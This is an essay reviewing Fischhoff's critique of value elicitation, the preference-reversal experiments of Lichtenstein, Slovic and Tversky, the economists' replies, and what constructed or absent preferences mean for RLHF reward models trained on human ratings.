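# Fischhoff's critique of value elicitation and what it means for learning human values

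## Fischhoff's question and three answers to it

Value elicitation means asking people questions, or giving them choices, to learn what they value. Pollsters do it, as do doctors helping a patient choose between treatments and economists working out whether a regulation is worth its cost. People usually accept the answers without much thought, but the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff worried about cases where it is unclear what the answers mean. He set out this worry in a 1991 article in *American Psychologist*, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?"

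*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a study in which 190 citizens said what they would pay for each of five public goods, including air quality in the Grand Canyon. A respondent who lives two thousand miles away and has never visited might say $40, and the form would record the same figure whatever the reason for her answer. She may have had a firm sense of what the air was worth to her before anyone asked. She may have worked the figure out on the spot, from what she thinks about nature, taxes and what a decent person would give. Or she may have no view and be giving a number because an interviewer is waiting for one, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

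### Why the question was pressing around 1990

Fischhoff came to the problem through the study of risk. He was born in Detroit in 1946, did his graduate work under Daniel Kahneman at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and worked at Decision Research, a group in Oregon, before moving to Carnegie Mellon University. Decisions about risk require both facts about what might happen and a view of how much each outcome would matter, and somebody has to ask the people affected for that view.

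Governments wanted the answer in dollars. An agency that sets a pollution limit has to compare the cost to industry with the benefit to everyone else, and many of the benefits, such as a clear view, have no market price. Economists estimated these values with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would be willing to pay for a public good, even one they will never use, such as a pristine lake in a place they cannot reach. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, list recent applications to wetlands, groundwater, water quality and forest wildlife. They also expected a court ruling to force a substantial redrafting of the US Department of the Interior's rules for assessing damage to natural resources. Because the surveys had a bearing on regulation and damage claims, it mattered a good deal whether the $40 reflected a real value.

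This was an odd position for economists, who had mostly refused to ask people what they prefer and had inferred it from what people choose. Psychologists asked all the time but tended to think the answer depended on context. *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume that Fischhoff edited with the economist Charles Manski in 2000, presents the two fields this way. With contingent valuation, some economists adopted the psychologists' method but kept their own assumption that a definite preference lay behind each answer.

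Fischhoff had been criticizing this work for several years. In 1986 he and Lita Furby wrote a critique of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study that put a value on better visibility in the eastern United States. Two years later they complained that contingent valuation questionnaires left out important information. In a progress report to the EPA, *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, Fischhoff (1997) was no less critical of ordinary surveys, writing that such policy questions were far more complex and novel than those survey research conventionally handles.

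### Articulated values, basic values and partial perspectives

In his 1991 article, Fischhoff describes a range of positions on what people bring to a question, each of which implies a different job for the person asking. At one end is the view that people have articulated values on most things, which they have already worked out and can simply report. At the other end is the view that people have only basic values, which are general, and must derive from them an answer to any specific and unfamiliar question. In between is the view that people have partial perspectives, which are stable but cover only part of the issue.

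If values are articulated, the elicitor should measure them carefully. She should word the question clearly, give no hints, and offer a scale fine enough to record what the respondent thinks. The respondent does not need a number or even words in mind beforehand, only a definite opinion that patient questioning can bring out. Fischhoff had described this attitude years earlier in a chapter with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, first published in 1980 and reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988). They called it "an article of faith" among students of value and choice, along with the belief that a method of asking is a neutral tool.

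The same chapter lists what happens when the faith is misplaced. A confusing question produces random error. A question that hints at the proper response produces systematic error. For example, if the canyon survey offers a list of payments starting at $100, respondents will gather that $5 is not a serious answer. Questioning can also make judgments too extreme, because a crisp question suggests that respondents should have a crisp opinion. "In such cases, the method becomes the message," the three write. Someone who acts on the elicited value may then be bold when they should be cautious, or the reverse. And a half-formed view now looks finished, so nobody gives it the further thought it needs.

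The basic-values position is that people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values because they "cannot know what they want in all possible situations" (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006, *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*). Our canyon respondent may care about unspoiled places, dislike waste and want her children to see what she has seen, but none of these values specifies a dollar amount. To get from them to $40, she has to make a series of inferences, and she will look for cues to guide her. Some cues will help, but others have nothing to do with her values or come from somebody who wants a particular answer.

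An elicitor who accepts this has to explain what is being offered, help respondents see which of their values bear on it, and give them time to think. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein thought there might be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the elicitor admits to helping create the value. They did not promise that it would work. Some inconsistencies in what a person wants may be so basic that no amount of care will remove them.

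If the respondent already has a settled view, however, the elicitor's help at best wastes time. At worst, it weakens a sound conviction by treating it as tentative and adding new considerations. Respondents who say they know what they think are sometimes right, and an elicitor who never believes them will also do harm. This harm gets less attention than the harm of assuming settled views that people don't have, probably because those who write about constructed preferences (preferences that people form while answering, partly from cues in the question) mostly study questions where the risk of unsettling a sound view is small.

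Partial perspectives are easiest to see in a person who has thought about an issue from one side at a time. A keen hiker may know exactly how she feels about haze over a canyon and exactly how much she resents a rise in her electricity bill. Both views are stable, but she has never put them together, and a question about paying for cleaner air through higher bills requires her to. She will answer as a hiker if the survey is about national parks and as a bill payer if it is about the cost of living. A good elicitor asks from several angles, shows the respondent where her answers conflict, and lets her decide what to do about it.

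A wrong diagnosis does harm here too. If the woman had already reconciled the two, going over the issue again only makes her answer less clear. If she has no real view from either side, an elicitor who presents her with several ready-made perspectives is supplying the answer and may then mistake it for a view the woman already held.

### When a ready answer is likely

Fischhoff chooses between the positions by looking at the question and the person's history with it. People are more likely to have articulated values on a matter when it is familiar, has consequences for them, and is discussed in public. Familiarity gives them occasions to think about it, consequences give them a motive, and public discussion lets them hear arguments they would not have come up with and try out their own on other people.

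An easy case is whether to pay more rent for a flat that is twenty minutes nearer to work. Most working adults have faced some version of this choice, lived with the results every day, and probably discussed it often with friends. Someone asked what the twenty minutes are worth may need a moment to find a number, but she is drawing on views she already holds. Careful, neutral questioning is the right way to elicit them, and a long guided discussion of the meaning of commuting would be a bit absurd.

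The canyon question does badly on all these counts for most people. Our respondent has never bought clean air for a distant place, so she has no past purchases to compare. Her answer will not noticeably change her life. Any public discussion she has heard was about whether pollution is bad, which does not help her much in deciding how many dollars a given reduction in haze is worth. A single survey question will get a figure from her, but it is hard to believe she had one before she was asked.

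The conditions are matters of degree, and an issue can meet some without meeting others. Capital punishment gets a lot of public discussion but touches few people directly, so we would expect many people to have firm views on some part of it and little on the rest. The conditions also apply to a person and a question together, not to a topic, so "Do people have stable values about the environment?" is too broad to answer. Someone who guides tours in the canyon may have a fully articulated view about the air there, and the respondent two thousand miles away may have one about whether the federal government should protect parks at all.

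### How strong the claim is

The 1991 article can sound much stronger than this when it is quoted in passing. Kahneman and colleagues cite it, with two other works, for the implied claim that people do not have preferences in the sense used in economic theory. Preferences in that sense must obey strict logical rules, including procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking must give the same order of preference. A person can sometimes break that rule and still know that she would rather have the shorter commute. Without the qualification about economic theory, the claim becomes that people have no preferences at all. Fischhoff's title raises that possibility, but his article does not conclude it.

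Kahneman and colleagues also think people have something in mind before they are asked. They propose that people have attitudes, which are tendencies to like or dislike a thing more or less strongly, and that a dollar figure is one way of expressing an attitude. The study with the canyon question gives them some support. Its 190 citizens attended two sessions of two hours each, two weeks apart. In one session they stated dollar amounts, and in the other they rated the same five goods on four scales, such as importance relative to other problems in society. Both methods put the goods in much the same order, with rank correlations between .67 and 1.00 (1.00 being the identical order). This evidence is coarse because there were only five goods to rank, and it concerns group averages, which can be steady while individuals' answers change. But it fits badly with the idea that respondents were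 making up everything on the spot. They seem to have known roughly which goods they cared about more, though that is much less than knowing a dollar value for each.

Other writers in the same tradition also hedge. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, says that preferences are "often" constructed during elicitation, not merely revealed by it. His evidence comes partly from preference reversals, where people favour one option when asked one way and the other when asked in an equivalent way. The word "often" allows for cases, such as the rent question, where elicitation merely reveals a preference.

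### From labile values to four steps

The idea was already more than ten years old when the 1991 article appeared. In their 1980 chapter, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described labile values, whose expression shifts easily with the wording of a question, its order or the form of the answer. Around the same time they drew up a table of influences that can cause these shifts, and they returned to it in their 2006 chapter. The table sorts the influences according to whether they come from the person, the thing she is evaluating, the way she has to respond, or the surrounding context. Psychologists first saw many of these influences as nuisances that spoiled experiments, and only later as worth studying for their own sake.

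During the 1990s Fischhoff's attention shifted towards how respondents interpret the question. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick (1999), in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, point out that people may evaluate a different offer from the one the researcher had in mind. Respondents add details to a bare survey question to make it real enough to answer, and drop details from a rich one to make it manageable. They may also not believe the offer as described. Somebody who says $0 for the canyon may value the air highly but expect the agency to waste the money, in which case an analyst who reads the zero as indifference is wrong. This problem is separate from having no values to report, though the two can look much the same to an analyst.

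He also tried to improve on the standard survey. With an EPA grant of just under $100,000, he worked on a method for situations in which, according to the EPA's *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach*, one cannot expect meaningful responses within the limits of a survey interview. The team applied it to a river cleanup and to the energy tax that the Clinton administration proposed early in its first term. Fischhoff reported that it was possible to specify both tasks fully and that citizens were willing to take an active part. But even with this fuller procedure, the answers showed a "mixed pattern" of the sensitivities one would want from a valid measurement. People also seemed to understand in general that money given to one environmental cause is not available for another, but had trouble applying this to particular cases.

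In a later statement of the approach, *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2005) divides any act of evaluation into four steps: specifying the question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for that question from more general basic values, and expressing the value in a public form. For the canyon, someone must first specify how much clearer the air would be, on how many days, and who would pay and how. The respondent must then understand all of this, including what a given improvement in visibility would look like. She then has to work out what the improvement is worth to her and express that value in dollars, a rating, or a vote.

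The list is useful because a bad answer can come from any of the steps, and each needs a different remedy. Better photographs may help a respondent who has misunderstood, but not one who understands and cannot decide how much she cares. The third step is nearly automatic for the rent question, because she derived that value years ago, but it is most of the task for the canyon. The wording of that step also suggests that Fischhoff had by then moved towards the basic-values end of his own range, at least for environmental goods, and the 2006 chapter makes the point about people in general. But he never said that people always have to derive a value at the time they are asked for it.

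The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI models. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a single score. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the existence of human preferences, in some form, as a starting assumption of RLHF. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people who judge ambiguous or value-laden outputs may be constructing their preferences as they go, or may have none. A reward model learns from the recorded judgment, as the canyon analyst learns from the $40, and the record does not show whether the person already had a preference, constructed one while answering, or had none.

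## Are preferences stable? The experiments and the economists' reply

A single answer cannot show whether a person had a preference before she was asked, but two answers can help. Suppose we ask her to choose between two things, and later ask how much money each is worth to her. If she had a settled preference, she should put the higher price on the thing she chose. This requirement is called procedure invariance. Physical measurement meets it easily, since the same stone turns out heavier whether we compare two stones with a pan balance or a sliding scale. Economists need it because they treat choices and prices as two measures of the same preference.

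### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the laboratory that students often broke this rule when they evaluated gambles. To see whether the result held elsewhere, they put a computer, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer on the balcony of the Four Queens casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) analysed 53 complete games that 44 volunteers played with their own money. Seven of the players were casino dealers, and the others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

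The players saw pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, 1 chance in 12 to lose 24.
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, 10 chances in 12 to lose 5.

Each of these wins 9 chips on average. In the first part of the game, the player chose one bet from each pair and played it. In the second part, he saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which he would sell each. A spin of the roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. A player gains nothing by bluffing under these rules. If a bet is worth 9 chips to him and he asks for 15, he will miss an offer of 12 that he would have been glad to take.

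Players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, but Slovic reports in his 1995 review that 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, this reversal was slightly less common, occurring in 185 of the 229 cases where players chose the safe bet (81%). The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, happened only 10% of the time.

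The players put a higher price on the long shot in 86% of the pairs. This is evidence against one defense of stable preferences, which might say that the players chose almost at random because the two bets had the same average payoff and they hardly cared which one they got. If that were so, which bet they priced higher should have been almost random too.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether reversals occur simply because people inflate their selling prices, or enjoy playing long shots and price them so as to keep them. They used unfavourable bets, mirror images of the favourable ones, which players would pay to get rid of. Anyone who had inflated prices to keep playing would produce fewer reversals with these bets. Instead the pattern flipped, as the psychologists had predicted. In 76% of the cases where players chose the unfavourable long shot, they later put a worse price on it than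 on the other bet.

They proposed that someone who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win, or lose if the bet looks bad, and adjusts too little for everything else. The 79-chip prize therefore raises the price she puts on the long shot. When she chooses between bets, she doesn't have to produce a number, so the size of the prize influences her less and the chance of winning influences her more.

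These reversals can cost money. Say a woman values the long shot at 20 chips and the safe bet at 10, but would choose the safe bet if offered both. If she trades at those prices, she will pay 20 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 10. She has lost 10 chips without playing either bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown in earlier work that some people who stuck to the pattern could be exploited in this way.

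### Is the preference or the method at fault?

A reversal could have two causes. Her preferences might be intransitive, meaning she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that same sum to the safe bet. Or her preferences might be transitive when she chooses but come out differently when she names prices, which is a failure of procedure invariance. The difference matters because theorists can allow for intransitivity and still say that people have preferences, which is much harder to say if procedure invariance fails.

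Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by offering a fixed sum of cash as another option. Somebody who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher might be offered a sum between her two prices, say 15 chips in the example above. She chooses between the 15 chips and each bet, which gives four possible results.

| Long shot or 15 chips? | Safe bet or 15 chips? | Diagnosis |
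|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 15 chips | Her preferences run in a circle |
| 15 chips | 15 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| 15 chips | Safe bet | She did both |

The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40 and 50%. Only 10% of these were intransitive. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all the reversals. A typical participant said that the long shot was worth at least 20 chips to her and then chose 15 chips over it. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to be consistent with her choices. There is no more reason to treat the choices as her true preference than the prices.

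If people misprice bets because the prizes are also in money, then non-monetary prizes should reduce reversals. Slovic and two colleagues tested bets with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. That is a big drop, but 24% is still a lot, so something else must also cause reversals. They also occur outside gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. About three quarters chose the earlier payment, and about three quarters put a higher cash value on the later one.

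### Lives, money and 34 causes of death

Gambles are a strange place to look for people's values, and people whose preferences between gambles are unstable might still know what they want when lives are at stake. In a 1988 study, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two highway safety programs. Program X saved more lives than Program Y but cost more for each life saved. When people had to choose, 67% chose Program X.

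Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and had to fill it in so that the programs would be equally attractive. Program X's cost in the original problem was $55 million. If a respondent who had to supply that figure wrote $30 million, she judged X to be as good as Y at $30 million, so she should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. The researchers inferred each person's choice in this way, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured Program X.

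Different people answered the two versions, so the study cannot show that any one person reversed. But the gap between 67% and 4% is far too wide to come from chance differences between the groups. The researchers thought that people look for a good reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is a very good one. Filling in a blank makes them work out an exchange rate between lives and dollars, which is harder and draws attention to the cost. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins found the same split between qualitative and quantitative tasks, with rating scales in between. A transport department could therefore get public support for either program by picking the method, and it isn't obvious which method it should pick.

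In a 1979 study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a loss to society a death was from each of 34 causes, ranging from smoking to nuclear accidents. Respondents said how many times greater or smaller each loss was than a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Gregory and colleagues later used the results in their critique of environmental surveys.

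The multipliers hardly changed when the standard was a hundred times smaller, although anyone with a dollar value in mind should have given multipliers a hundred times larger. The group with the $1,000,000 standard gave a death caused by alcohol a multiplier of 0.91, or $910,000, while the group with the $10,000 standard gave it 0.89, or $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' average multipliers correlated at .94.

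People agreed closely about which deaths were worse, and even about how much worse, while the dollar values were off by a factor of a hundred. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, such as that respondents might have ignored the dollar figure and treated the standard as "an ordinary bad loss". Even then, the dollar values would be doubtful, because people who already had such values would have found the figure difficult to ignore. The study is hard to reconcile with the view that people make everything up as they go, but it also gives reason to doubt that the dollar values can be used.

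The stable ordering has limits too. All 34 items were deaths, and respondents judged all of them in the same way. When Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, so even the order depended on the method.

### The economists' reply

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott challenged this finding in 1979 with experiments they called "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen ways in which the reversals might be irrelevant to economics and set out to control for them. They paid people according to their decisions, let them say that they were indifferent, checked for effects of order and income, and looked for signs of bargaining. They also had economists run the sessions, because one item on the list was that the original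 experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave peculiarly. The reversals persisted under all these controls.

Other economists tried larger prizes, and one put the cash on the desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat. Letting people trade bets in an experimental market did not eliminate the reversals either. But Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, did eliminate them, using markets that, according to Slovic, combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

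This is the best evidence on the economists' side, and Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposed a general theory to explain such results, the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, under this hypothesis, everyone has coherent preferences but does not always act on them. Biases can influence what people do in an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience, and enough at stake, they find out what they really want and their choices settle down. On this view, the casino results show what beginners do, because the players priced each bet only once.

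The hypothesis is attractive because a lot of economic life does involve repetition and real losses. In an earlier paper, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, and says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That seems a fair reason for using the theory to predict market prices, but it gives us no reason to think that a particular person had a preference before she entered the market.

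The evidence is mixed on whether practice generally makes people's choices fit the standard theory. Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis and found that violations of the theory often persisted through repeated trials with money at stake, sometimes in markets. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, also call the evidence mixed, but point to several experiments in which choices moved towards the rational benchmark. Sugden cites a 2001 experiment he ran with Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer as a case of persistence, while Ferreira and Gravel cite the same experiment as a case of convergence. Both may be right, since people's choices can become more consistent and still violate the theory.

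In his 1996 comment on Plott, which Sugden quotes, Kahneman objected that the method of argument credits people with hidden rationality when their behavior shows none. He compared this to a science of vision that explains only illusions and treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Likewise, whatever leads people to overprice a long shot probably also affects their prices when those prices look sensible.

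### Does a market reveal a preference or train one?

Even where a market does remove reversals, it may do so without revealing any underlying preference. After losing money a few times, the woman who priced the long shot at 20 chips and the safe bet at 10 has a strong motive to bring her prices and her choices into line. She can lower her price for the long shot or start choosing it, and either change will end the losses. If she had a real preference all along, she will presumably make the change that fits it, but she will end up just as consistent if she had none.

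Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec illustrated this possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked students whether they would buy various products, such as wine and computer accessories, for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then the students stated the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered considerably more, yet nearly all the students offered more for the better wine. The prices made sense relative to one another, but their general level was arbitrary, much as with the 34 causes of death. In further experiments with unpleasant sounds, the effect did not fade with experience, and bidding against other people did not necessarily reduce it.

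Later attempts to repeat these results found weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that an arbitrary number had only very weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods, and none on lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment with unpleasant sounds and also found a much weaker effect. So most people probably do have a rough idea of what they would pay for a bottle of wine, and a random number doesn't change it very much. The logical point still holds, because we would see orderly prices both from somebody with stable preferences and from somebody who made up one price and kept the rest consistent with it. But the original experiment is now only weak evidence that people commonly do the latter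 with ordinary goods.

### Attitudes in place of preferences

Kahneman and colleagues replace preferences with attitudes, which would explain why the order of people's valuations is stable but the dollar amounts are not. An economic preference ranks whole bundles of goods, whereas an attitude is a judgment of one thing, as the person happens to picture it, against other things of its kind.

They have other evidence, besides the survey with the canyon question, that different questions tap the same attitude. In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum each evaluated some of 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some said what they would pay, and others rated political support, importance or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The issues ranked similarly on all four measures, with correlations between .76 and .87. In another study,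 people read about companies that had injured their customers. The cases ranked in much the same order whether people rated how outrageous the conduct was, rated how severely to punish it or set dollar awards.

The theory also explains why quantity matters so little. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This makes more sense if each person pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil, felt bad about it, and expressed the feeling in dollars, because people who were paying for the number of birds saved would have offered much more to save 200,000 than 2,000.

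On this account, we should expect reversals. Kahneman and colleagues asked one group how important it was to deal with damage to coral reefs, and another about a rise in a type of cancer among the elderly. The reefs were rated more important, 3.78 to 3.24. Each group then saw the other problem, with instructions to consider both, and the ratings were 4.26 for the cancer and 3.62 for the reefs. People probably first compared the reef damage with other environmental problems, which made it look serious, and the cancer with other health problems, which made it look minor. Seeing the two together probably reminded them that they care more about health.

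As a description of surveys about public goods I find this hard to beat.

It is less clear how far Kahneman and colleagues' account extends, because all the evidence comes from hypothetical questions about public issues. They grant that one could accept the account for such questions and keep the standard model for more consequential decisions, although they doubt that attitudes stop mattering when people actually pay.

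### What would settle it

Consistency after practice doesn't show whether people discover their preferences or construct them, since both accounts predict it. A better test would give one group a high starting price and another a low one, then let both practise for a long time. If practice uncovers a preference, the two groups should finish with similar prices, but if it constructs one, each group should become consistent around a different price.

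One could also question people after they leave the market, in a way they have not practised. Someone who has discovered how much she likes the long shot should give answers consistent with that preference whether she is choosing, pricing or filling in a blank. If she has only learned to avoid losing chips in one game, the reversals should return when the game changes.

Another test is to show people their conflicting answers and see what they do. Kahneman described two informal observations of this in letters to Sugden. In one problem, people say whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing a ticket they had already paid for, or after losing the same amount in cash. Those who first refused to replace the ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, but those who began with the cash still chose to buy. They seemed to recognise one answer as more their own. In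 the other problem, people chose between public health programs described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. When they saw that their answers conflicted, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense of which was right. This test is harder to interpret than the others, because someone who changes her answer may have been persuaded by a new argument rather than have discovered a preference she already had. But the people who were dumbfounded seem to have had no preference to discover.

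Discovery is probably the better account of preferences for things people buy, use and buy again. Gregory and colleagues place goods on a continuum of market experience, running from groceries through appliances, cars and homes to air quality, which has no market. Somebody who tries a new brand of coffee learns whether she likes it and whether she paid too much. This fits the conditions under which Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values. Gambles are a harder case. They pay out in money, which everybody understands, but a player learns very little about what a bet was worth to him from winning or losing it once. In the markets that removed reversals, people may therefore have learned mostly how to set prices.

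People usually get no such correction for distant public goods. The canyon respondent could answer the same survey every month for ten years and never learn whether $40 was too much. Her attitude to the canyon may well be stable, but she probably constructed the $40 figure when asked for one.

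## What learning from human judgments assumes, and what constructed answers do to it

An analyst who doubts the canyon respondent's $40 can go back and read the survey question. This is harder with a reward model, because developers train it on many thousands of judgments, using a formula with no place for how they asked. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each output a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one output to the other:

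P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the judgments people gave as probable as possible.

The scores are supposed to be fixed, so the gap between two outputs should be the same regardless of who compares them, when, or in what format. Anything that leads a rater to pick the lower-scoring output counts as noise, and the formula predicts many such choices when the scores are close and very few when they are far apart. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that developers assume even more when they collect only one judgment per pair, since this makes sense only if different raters and framings are interchangeable. That assumption extends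 procedure invariance to differences between raters.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single score can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. Such a person chooses as if maximizing the average of that score. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that essentially none of the axioms hold in that setting, because preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular.

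### The highway programs as training data

The experiment with highway programs is a good illustration, though nobody trains a reward model on them. Program X, which saved more lives, got 67% of the direct choices but only 4% of those inferred from matching, in which people fill in a missing figure. Suppose a developer records every judgment as a vote for X or Y and fits the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between the two programs' scores is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of X's share to Y's.

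| Source of the judgments | Share favouring X | Score gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | +0.71 |
| Half choices, half matching | 35.5% | −0.60 |
| Matching only | 4% | −3.18 |

X gets the higher score only if more than about 73% of the judgments come from choices. Collecting more judgments doesn't change this. If the judgments are split equally, the standard error of the gap falls from about 0.21 with 100 judgments to about 0.02 with 10,000. The developer becomes very sure that the gap is −0.60, but that number still depends on the mix of formats, which somebody may have chosen for convenience.

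Careless raters would do much less damage than a change of format, which can reverse the gap. If a random 30% of the choice votes went to the wrong program, X's share would fall from 67% to 57% and the gap from 0.71 to 0.27, but X would still win. Random errors that affect fewer than half the votes shrink the gap without reversing it.

Errors also do more harm when the two outputs being compared are close. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Swapping a random half of the labels, which leaves no information in them, changed which output a small reward model scored higher in 44% of test pairs. Swapping only the 30% of labels for which the outputs were closest did so in 40%. If people mostly construct their answers when a comparison is close, the cues that sway them will affect the judgments where errors matter most.

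### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), nearly 1,400 people talked with AI models and rated the answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings. The same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

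These percentages overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same AI answer, and people should rate different answers differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues counted a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate rose to about 55%, and it was almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. Since four models reply to each opening prompt, this suggests that raters were mostly reacting to differences between the answers.

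The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differ in meaning. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. The other three pairs are a better test, although a single researcher judged them equivalent. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ratings were much more consistent when the case was easy. On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of the paired ratings were within 15 points, compared with 58% on the reactor prompts.

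The clearest cases are 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were the same. The two ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. That answer could be read as either balanced or evasive.

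Even here, the percentages describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on content. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But the rater may have had a view each time. Perhaps the greeting looked poor next to three livelier ones and fine next to three worse ones, which would be a context effect of the kind Kahneman and colleagues found with coral reefs.

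### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. They drew five raters at a time and compared verdicts from different groups. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, which would be 11% of the 150 prompts, and another 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two, since together they make 28 flips, or nearly 19%. Some flips would also happen by chance with only five raters.

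They found that the more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and concluded that inconsistency makes labels more lenient. This result depends on an odd measure of consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of her ratings. But Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a careful rater's ratings may well vary widely within a theme.

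High raters may also look consistent because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary, as when someone gives every prompt about self-harm between 95 and 100. Dividing by a person's usual spread corrects for this if she rates everything high, but not if she rates only certain themes high. Ghafouri and colleagues report no test that excludes ratings near the top. Their measure also varied more between themes than between people, as we would expect if some themes attract high ratings. The claim about leniency therefore deserves much less weight than the repeated ratings of identical answers.

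All of this concerns ratings, but most reward models learn from choices between two outputs. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and justify the choice, but 200 times secretly showed them the answer they had rejected. They didn't object to 91% of these swaps. One person had picked an answer connecting the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". This shows that people can easily defend a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choice was arbitrary. Some of them probably noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it, often only in a questionnaire afterwards.

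### The case for the standard model

Many comparisons are clear-cut. If one answer gives the right capital of France and the other doesn't, almost everyone will choose the same one no matter how the developer asks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and their Goldman Sachs pair supports it.

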